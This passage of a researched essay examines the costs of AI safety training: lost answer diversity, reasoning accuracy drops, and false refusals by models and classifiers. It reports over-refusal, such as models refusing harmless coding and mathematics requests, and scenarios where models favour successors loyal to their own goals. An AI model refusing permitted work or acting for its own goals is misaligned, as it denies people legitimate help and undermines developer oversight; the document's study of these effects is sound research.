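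Alignment training also makes a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, one that had only been pretrained and one that had also gone through instruction training and RLHF. The researchers asked each version 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped answers with similar wording. The pretrained version averaged 9.3 different answers per question, compared with 3.6 for the aligned version.

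Some of that variety was probably worthless. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model that gives nine different answers to a factual question presumably gets several wrong. Grouping by wording also counts two phrasings of the same fact as different answers.

The loss still matters to anyone who checks an answer by asking the same question several times, because agreement between the aligned model's answers is weaker evidence that they are right. All ten of its answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the pretrained model.

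Variety matters in creative work. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compares the pretrained and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests, grouping the answers by meaning. The pretrained version's answers were more varied, but another language model rated them lower in quality. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) extends the comparison to tasks where unpredictability helps.

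One way to recover the lost variety is to have both versions write the text together, with a program selecting which one continues at each point. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this on long stories. The pair's stories varied substantially more in plot and emotional intensity than the aligned model's, at comparable quality. But the developer has to keep two models running.

### Adding safety earlier in training

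Most alignment training comes after pretraining, when the model has already acquired most of its abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added safety material to pretraining itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they included synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well.

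The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. Before any further training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. After both went through identical instruction and safety training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

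The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the researchers added the documents only near the end of training. Tice and colleagues understate this loss when they call it a "minimal safety tax". On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the score of the model trained on the documents throughout fell from 66% to 55%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost about two thirds of its margin over chance. On MMLU, both models trained on the documents late fell from 53% to 47%, though the researchers describe the scores as largely consistent.

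It is hard to know how much of this loss the safety content caused. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, because each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance. The creators of the ordinary training text had also tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might have lowered the scores. A model trained with the same amount of synthetic text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help settle the question.

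*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, that safety and general ability improved together. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and instruction training. The researchers gave the model a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. For each one, it wrote out the goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, and then a full answer. Another model filtered out poor examples, and the researchers trained the original model on the rest.

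In Qwen3-4B, this mid-training reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 34.1% to 6.6% and raised the average score on general benchmarks from 47.6% to 73.1%. Most of the benchmark gain should not count as a benefit of safety, because the mid-trained model had practised answering questions, while the baseline had received no instruction training.

Comparing the models after both had received instruction training is fairer. The strongest baseline was trained on answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model. For Qwen3-8B, that baseline scored 78.3% on the general benchmarks and the mid-trained model scored 78.1%. Harmful requests succeeded 10.5% of the time with the baseline and 3.4% with the mid-trained model. Qwen3-8B therefore became safer with almost no change in general ability. Qwen3-4B still gained nearly seven points, but extra practice on ordinary requests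 may explain that.

Developers can also remove material from the pretraining data. In a 2021 experiment described by Ouyang and colleagues, Ngo and colleagues wrote a set of harmful phrases and removed every document that a language model rated as likely to lead to them. Models trained on the remaining data wrote less harmful text and were slightly worse at predicting text in general. Tice and colleagues instead filtered out most discussion of AI, removing about 9% of the pretraining data. The average benchmark score fell by only one point, to 48%.

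Neither filter targeted dangerous technical knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite other work showing that rigorous filtering can keep a model from learning much about a chosen technical subject. That gap is intended, so the loss to measure is in neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary biology when the filter removes material on biological weapons.

### Safety content and instruction training

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of safety content. InstructGPT's training contained no refusals, and GPT-4's training combined refusals with instruction training. Lin and colleagues excluded the effect of instruction training by using an instruction-trained model as their baseline, but their RLHF data rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness.

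Bai and colleagues varied the safety content separately, in models that learn to predict which answers people prefer. They made the harmlessness examples count ten times as much in training and measured how well each model could recognise the more helpful of two answers. Accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. So safety and helpfulness do compete, but much less in a large model. But these models only score answers, so the result may not carry over to the chatbots trained with them.

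Zhao and colleagues' data allow a more direct test. In the last stage of training, they gave some models about 10,000 safety examples and others about 10,000 general examples. The table shows the average general scores for models with and without mid-training before this stage.

| Model | Mid-training | Safety examples only | General examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 51.9% | 51.1% |
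| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 61.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 66.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 72.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 78.8% | 78.2% |

The safety examples made all six models safer than the general examples did, and only one had a lower general score, by half a point. The study contains 15 such pairs, including models trained on other researchers' safety data or on Claude's answers. On average, the models trained only on safety examples scored 0.6 points higher than their counterparts. The largest loss was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, since each score is an average over about 2,100 questions.

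This is the best evidence here that safety content need not lower general scores, but the result depends on how the safety examples are written. The researchers' examples explain what the user wants and what might follow from helping, so they also give the model practice in reasoning. Short refusals don't give it that practice, and they may harm a reasoning model more, because its scores depend on the steps it writes out.

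The proportion of harmful requests in the training data also affects a model's scores. When Zhao and colleagues used only harmful requests in mid-training, none of the test attacks succeeded, but the model's general scores fell and it refused far more harmless requests. A mixture with one quarter harmful requests gave the best overall balance.

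## Why do some reasoning models lose accuracy after safety training?

Developers often make a reasoning model by training a chat model further on problems in mathematics, science and programming, so that it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. This tends to undo some of the model's earlier safety training, so developers train it for safety again. In some experiments the second round of safety training has halved the model's accuracy on difficult questions, while in others it has made almost no difference.

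### Two kinds of safety data

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. All three started as the same Qwen chat model. The researchers trained every parameter using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses word for word. Each model went through 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, five times.

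They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model reasons at length about each request before refusing.

The table shows the results for s1.1. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers on a school mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions and a broader mathematics test. The last row gives the share of 1,000 new harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

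| Test | Qwen chat model | s1.1 | s1.1 after DirectRefusal | s1.1 after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA | 40.4% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH-500 | 65.2% | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average | 40.8% | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 16.7% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left s1.1 less accurate than the chat model was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. From these results alone, more safety seems to mean less accuracy, and Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seems unavoidable.

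The other two models don't fit that conclusion so well. After SafeChain, LIMO's score on GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO became no safer, so a gain in safety can't explain its 8-point loss. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain, which is two questions out of 198, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. With DirectRefusal it lost 15 points. The same procedure therefore lowered GPQA scores by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model and the data.

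### Refusals that look like lost ability

Every example in both datasets was a harmful request. A model can do well on such data by learning to refuse everything, and if it then refuses an exam question, the refusal counts as a wrong answer on the benchmark.

Some reasoning models seem to lose accuracy because safety training teaches them to refuse harmless requests. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three smaller DeepSeek models on the DirectRefusal dataset and report that the fully fine-tuned versions often refused ordinary programming tasks. A common coding test had hidden these refusals because it wrote the first words of each answer for the model, which forced it to produce code. Those words also made normal reasoning models skip their chain of thought and score too low. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect this is why *SafeChain*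 reported good coding results after safety training. Huang and colleagues could not reconcile those results with the accuracy losses they had found.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger drop in a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. DirectRefusal lowered its score on MATH-500 from 81.4% to 10.2%, and its score on GPQA to 25.8%, about what guessing would give. The model also refused half of a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, often with the stock sentence from its training data. The researchers say this habit also explains why its answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's. If they are right, the model was refusing mathematics problems, and much of its apparent loss of reasoning was over-refusal. Counting the refusals among its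 wrong answers would show how much of the drop they account for.

Short refusals might also reduce accuracy more subtly, by teaching the model to stop thinking early. As this explanation predicts, DirectRefusal harmed accuracy more than SafeChain in all three of Huang and colleagues' models. But it also made them much safer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of short refusals. However, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues) found that safety examples with shorter reasoning can give a better balance of safety and accuracy, according to Xie and colleagues.

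### Changing fewer weights

Another explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites weights the model needs for reasoning, much as RLHF made chat models worse at translation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by keeping the DirectRefusal data and limiting how much training could change the weights.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction:

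new weights = old weights + scale × B × A

The weights form large grids of numbers. B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. At rank 1, a 5,000 by 5,000 grid of 25 million weights gets a correction that depends on only 10,000 numbers.

Earlier research had traced refusal to one or a few directions inside a model, which suggested that rank-1 corrections would be enough. Full fine-tuning changed most layers along roughly 40 to 100 directions, and most of those changes were presumably unnecessary for safety. With rank-1 corrections, the three models became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original models'. A few scores dropped slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming scores.

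This is strong evidence for overwriting. The short refusals were the same in both conditions, so they can't cause a large loss by themselves.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory, based on a much simpler linear model. If the correction's rank is higher than the safety task needs, the error it adds to the old ability is at most about

C × surplus rank ÷ number of dimensions the ability uses

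where C is the error of a model that never learned the ability. With a surplus of two and an ability spread over 100 dimensions, the added error is at most about 2% of C. Complex abilities like reasoning should therefore survive LoRA better than simple ones. In the one realistic test of this prediction, LoRA did not give a good balance between safety and the ability of a small chat model to follow instructions.

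LoRA doesn't prevent over-refusal, though, and reasoning benchmarks don't measure it. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA with DirectRefusal to Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.3%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 0.8% to 32%.

The amount of training also matters. Xie and colleagues found that just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38% to 89%. As they increased the number of examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Five passes through 1,000 examples may be far too much training.

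A more pessimistic possibility is that reasoning and safety compete inside the model, so no training method can fully protect both. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models became safer when the researchers removed neurons involved in reasoning, but not when they removed neurons at random. This is some evidence of competition, but a model that reasons badly may also be worse at giving harmful help. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with the chain of thought turned on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% in one model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, where the difference could be chance. Thinking seems to make these models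 somewhat less safe, but the LoRA results suggest that training can correct most of this without making their reasoning worse.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

Safety examples usually come from another model or from people. Xie and colleagues propose that training on this unfamiliar style shifts a model away from its own way of reasoning. In their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, the model first rewrites each example's chain of thought and answer in its own words. If a rewrite rambles or comments on the task, a filter restores the original text. The model then trains on the resulting examples.

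They tried this on the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 with DirectRefusal and two datasets that contain more reasoning, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
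| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples helped, but the model still lost between 9 and 16 points. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

It is less clear that style was the reason. Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces one fixed sentence with longer, more varied reasoning, and rewriting R1-ACT may loosen its fixed three-step structure. STAR-1's examples already reason at length about a safety policy, and rewriting them added only 3.4 points. If an unfamiliar style were the main problem, STAR-1 should have gained more.

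Xie and colleagues also show that accuracy falls as a model's answers become less similar to those it gave before safety training. This is almost inevitable, because a model that refuses a mathematics problem gives an answer that is both wrong and very different from the original. A better test kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. However, 600 original examples apparently gave an accuracy of 16.4% in the other experiment, so results may vary by more than ten points between runs.

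This test seems weak. The researchers cut off each response at 5,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and s1.1 scored half as much as an ordinary Qwen chat model on one of the four benchmarks. They also trained at the same high learning rate as Huang and colleagues (Tiansheng Huang worked on both papers), so there was a lot of lost accuracy to recover. They got their best result by combining rewritten examples with a form of LoRA and a lower learning rate. The model then averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score, and gave safe responses 98.7% of the time.

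Lee and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that it matters who writes the training responses. They took SafeChain's requests and had each model write its own responses. For harmful requests, they added an instruction telling the model to refuse, kept the responses that a safety filter accepted, and left the instruction out during training. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA on SafeChain's original responses lowered its average reasoning score from 64.9% to 60.9%, while training it with LoRA on its own responses lowered the score only to 64.4%. The model also became safer with its own responses, answering 29% of the harmful requests on one test instead of 47%.

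Their theory explains why this should help. Suppose a model's own response to a request passes the safety filter with probability a. Training it to give only acceptable responses, in whatever style, changes its behaviour by

−ln(a) + difference between the training examples and the model's own acceptable responses

Here both the total change and the difference are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. On a harmless request, a is close to 1, so the first term almost disappears. If the training responses come from the model itself, the second term is zero too, and training on them changes almost nothing. Training on another model's responses adds a change that safety didn't require. A smaller change doesn't guarantee better reasoning, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but it leaves less room for damage.

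This problem also arises outside safety training. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) recommends matching ordinary training data to a model's own reasoning style for the same reason. Some of the safety tax may therefore be a general drawback of imitating another model.

### Reinforcement learning for safety

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a program rewards the good ones, so the model doesn't have to imitate an unfamiliar style. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the common way to make reasoning models safe. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and note that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

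The strongest result without a loss of accuracy comes from Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*. They trained two models on the same STAR-1 requests, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. AttaQ measures how harmless a model's responses are, and AIR-Bench measures how often it refuses risky requests. The last column averages four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
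|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% |
| | Imitation | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning made both models safer without lowering their average scores, and the gains in reasoning are small enough to be due to chance. But imitation didn't lower the averages either, which counts against Jia and colleagues' broader claim that supervised fine-tuning degrades reasoning. In their results, the losses came from training on other datasets. SafeChain lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 3 points and made the model less safe, and R2D-R1 lowered the average by nearly 8 points.

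They trained on STAR-1 at a tenth of the learning rate Xie and colleagues used and saw no loss in accuracy, whereas Xie and colleagues saw a loss of 17 points. The lower learning rate may explain the difference, but the models and tests were also different.

Jia and colleagues think imitation makes a model explore fewer approaches to a problem. As evidence, they found that imitation lowered the model's uncertainty after words such as "wait" and "but" in competition mathematics by about 12%, compared with 4% for reinforcement learning. Yet the model trained by imitation did slightly better than the original on the same problems (46.9% compared with 46.3%), so exploring fewer approaches doesn't seem to have hurt it.

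Reinforcement learning can still reduce accuracy. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open model, with a common method called GRPO. The model then solved ten fewer of 200 mathematics problems, falling from 93.0% to 88.0%, while its unsafe responses hardly changed (15.4% before and 15.2% after). Their own method tries random changes to the weights, moves towards those that score well, and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. With that method, the model solved only one fewer problem than before training, and unsafe responses fell to 9.9%. Each method was run only once, with very different amounts of data, so the results provide little evidence about which is better. But they show that a model can lose accuracy without becoming noticeably safer, as LIMO did.

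### SAVeR² and its definition of the tax

*SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as

the larger of zero and (reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

The formula therefore counts an improvement as zero tax. This is reasonable for a single exact measurement, but averaging its results over many noisy tests would show a tax even if safety training had no effect, because chance gains count as zero and so can't offset chance losses.

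The method combines several remedies. The model first learns to imitate about 100 safety examples, then trains with reinforcement learning on problems of moderate difficulty. A second language model grades each response on whether the chain of thought considers the risk, whether any of the text is malicious, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. The model also keeps training on mathematics, programming and other subjects, with rewards for correct answers.

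The most distinctive part deals with conflicts between the two goals. At each step, the program calculates a direction s that would improve safety and a direction r that would improve reasoning. If they point partly in opposite directions, it removes the conflicting part of s:

corrected s = s − ((s · r) ÷ (r · r)) × r

For example, if s is (3, −2) and r is (0, 1), the corrected direction is (3, 0). The model still moves 3 units towards safety but no longer moves backwards in reasoning. The protection is only approximate because it ignores effects that become important with large steps.

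The table gives averages over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The GRPO column shows the results of reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe responses.

| DeepSeek model | Before | After GRPO | After SAVeR² | Safety score before | Safety score after SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 44.2% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 65.5% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
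| 14 billion parameters | 73.4% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

By the paper's definition, the tax was 0.7 points for the middle model and zero for the other two. These figures are averages, and the middle model lost more in programming. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and small gains on three of the other tests offset less than half of that drop.

Both remedies seem to help a little, but it is hard to say which matters more. With both, the model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 and 33.7% on LiveCodeBench. Without the correction for conflicting directions, it scored 90.6% and 32.5%. Without the extra reasoning practice, it scored 90.6% and 30.1%. The model had no such extra practice before safety training, so comparing its scores before and after may understate the effect of safety training alone on accuracy.

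*SAVeR²* also reports a different result from Jia and colleagues for a model that both papers tested. After training on STAR-1, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 4 points on average in *SAVeR²* and nothing in *Beyond SFT*. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests, since the largest drops in *SAVeR²* were in programming and general knowledge, which Jia and colleagues did not test. The reported loss of 3.3 points on the 2024 competition problems was one question out of 30.

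### What the developers of leading models have reported

Nearly all of these models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and outside researchers added the safety training after the developers had finished them. Most of the papers also propose a remedy, which looks better when the baseline does badly. Together, the papers show that careless safety training can ruin a small reasoning model and that several changes that need few extra resources prevent most of the damage. They are much weaker evidence about the largest models, whose developers can combine safety and reasoning training from the start.

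*SAVeR²* includes one test at that scale, on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 itself. R1's score on MMLU, the only general test in the main comparison, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. But R1 had already been through DeepSeek's own safety training, so the drop reflects the effect of adding more.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF and found almost no change in average exam scores, but GPT-4 was not a reasoning model and its RLHF taught much more than safety. DeepSeek's technical report on R1, as quoted by Huang and colleagues, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The passage describes only the aim of this stage, which combined safety training with reasoning practice.

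In the same report, DeepSeek wrote that R1 scored 63.7% on a test of short factual questions in Chinese, but could have scored over 70% without the safety stage of its training. The score was lower because R1 had started refusing some of the questions.

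## How much legitimate help is lost to refusals and filters?

R1 could presumably have answered the Chinese questions it refused. A model can refuse to use an ability it still has, and benchmarks seldom show this because few of their questions sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. A model that refuses this question may still do well on a programming test, but it helps the person who asked no more than a model that can't program.

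The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses. Small changes in this rate matter because nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks every harmful request along with 0.5% of the rest. The filter blocks 4,995 legitimate requests (0.5% of 999,000), which is five sixths of everything it blocks. If the rate falls to 0.05%, it blocks about 500 legitimate requests, or one third of the total blocked.

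The filter may be worth having even at the higher rate. Someone who can't get help with a Python process loses a few minutes, while one good answer about nerve agents could help kill many people. But a developer who reports only the share of harmful requests caught leaves out people with legitimate requests, who make up most of those the filter affects.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

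Over-refusal tests consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023), an early example, found that several leading models refused many such requests because they were too sensitive to certain words. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying the question was "not meaningful".

OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, applies the same idea to ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, tests a model on 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A second model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal, or an indirect refusal that offers alternatives without answering. Both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate.

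The sorting is fairly reliable. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of the responses that both graded. The second judge's safety measures stopped it from grading some responses. This level of agreement is enough to detect a model that refuses 30% of harmless requests, but not to distinguish a refusal rate of 0.5% from one of 0.05%, because the judges disagree far more often than either model refuses.

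A simple count also gives every refusal the same weight. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from 1 to 5. A response that omits a key detail or offers a useful alternative gets a 2, while one that scolds the user and rejects even safe related requests gets a 5.

The classic over-refusal tests have become too easy, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as close to saturated. It tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, 5,914 of them benign. It also recorded blocks by the companies' filters separately from refusals by the models. Without that separation, a researcher might blame a model's training for a block caused by a filter.

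Even a good test of this kind overstates how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because its prompts were chosen as likely to cause one. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's legitimate requests sound dangerous, and the model refuses 10% of those and none of the others. Its false-refusal rate will be 10% on a test made up only of dangerous-sounding requests, but 0.1% in ordinary use. A toxicologist whose legitimate questions sound dangerous half the time will be refused on 5% of them, which is 50 times the average rate.

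### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI has tried to reduce false refusals by changing how its models decide what to refuse. It trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy. Researchers attach the policy to a request, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the chain of thought and the answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to produce the remaining chains of thought and answers from the request alone, so it has to recall the policy. Researchers then train it further with reinforcement learning.

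A model trained this way should be less likely to react to a single word, but it still has to choose between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions that asked o3 for the same figures about setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered the neutrally worded question in full and refused the blunter one, so a professional who wrote bluntly would have received no help.

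Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response and not the request. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, each response earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer.

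To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with the new method, and gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They also had people compare the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, and did the same for o3 and GPT-5. The percentages for helpfulness leave out ties.

| Comparison | Safe responses, refusal training | Safe responses, partial answers | Refusal-trained model more helpful | Partial-answer model more helpful |
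|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, because those two models differ in many other ways. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, the new method raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale while safety stayed the same. Developers can evidently improve on plain refusals without making models less safe.

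It is less clear how much of the gain went to people with legitimate requests. When a reasoning model graded the responses to the 9,000 prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a full point on malicious requests but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones. On this scale a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain on malicious requests probably came from politer refusals. But Yuan and colleagues say their grader tended to label ambiguous requests as malicious, so some users whose requests were labelled malicious may have had good reasons to ask.

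Partial answers can also withhold legitimate help. When asked the neutral question about fireworks, GPT-5 left out the figures o3 had supplied and offered a checklist of questions for the manufacturer. A licensed professional would have got more help from o3. The automatic grades don't capture losses like this, because they average helpfulness only over responses the grader considered safe, and o3's full answer would presumably have failed the safety check. The human comparisons include such cases, but the reviewers weren't the people who needed the answer. A count of refusals can also miss the loss, since GPT-5 did give a partial answer.

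### Constitutional classifiers

A company can also put a filter around a model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic's filter uses classifiers, separate models that score what the user sends and what Claude writes, and stop the exchange if a score is too high. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. Because the filter doesn't change the model, it causes none of the benchmark losses that come from training, but it does add refusals and use more compute.

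Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that a prototype set of classifiers covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with the same coverage refused about 1.74%. Among other changes, the researchers had greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the classifiers' blocking thresholds.

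The figure people usually quote is lower still, an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, and the filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But that filter covered only chemical weapons, so its narrower scope may explain part of the drop from 1.74%. The estimate also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase represents only about 19 of them. Allowing for chance, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

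The researchers allowed the filter to raise the false positive rate by up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench but only 0.5 points on ordinary multi-turn conversations. False positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a filter for chemical weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and compares four designs on real traffic. The table gives the compute each filter needs as a percentage of the older design's.

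| Design | Compute for the filter | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on requests and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap check, then a more expensive one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version starts with a probe, a simple classifier that needs almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the main model has already calculated. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to a second classifier, and 500 ended in a refusal. The probe can therefore wrongly flag tens of thousands of harmless exchanges without any of those users noticing.

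Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% of traffic that the older design refused when Cunningham and colleagues ran it themselves. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The paper defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries, including harmful ones, so the false-refusal rate should be slightly lower.

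The reduction in compute is much more impressive. Anthropic estimates that the added compute fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%. Expressed as a compute multiple, the measure used for interpretable models, that is a drop from about 1.24 to 1.01. The reduction did not make the system less safe, since the final version also held up best in Anthropic's own tests against misuse.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

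In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also redirects attempts at distillation, which means using its answers to train a competing model.

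Anthropic's early data showed that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback to the weaker model, according to the news report *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure for requests, because a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and each affected session had one fallback, the rate would be up to 0.25% of requests. Sessions are probably the better unit here, because a conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

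Less help is lost to a fallback than to a refusal, since the user still gets an answer. How much is lost depends on how much worse the substitute is at the task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* has the best available measurement, which is for the next release. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards are the only intended difference, which is true of hardly any comparison of safety training. The safeguards seem to have made the model fail about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do. Chance may account for part of the gap, because the standard error on a related science test was around 4 points.

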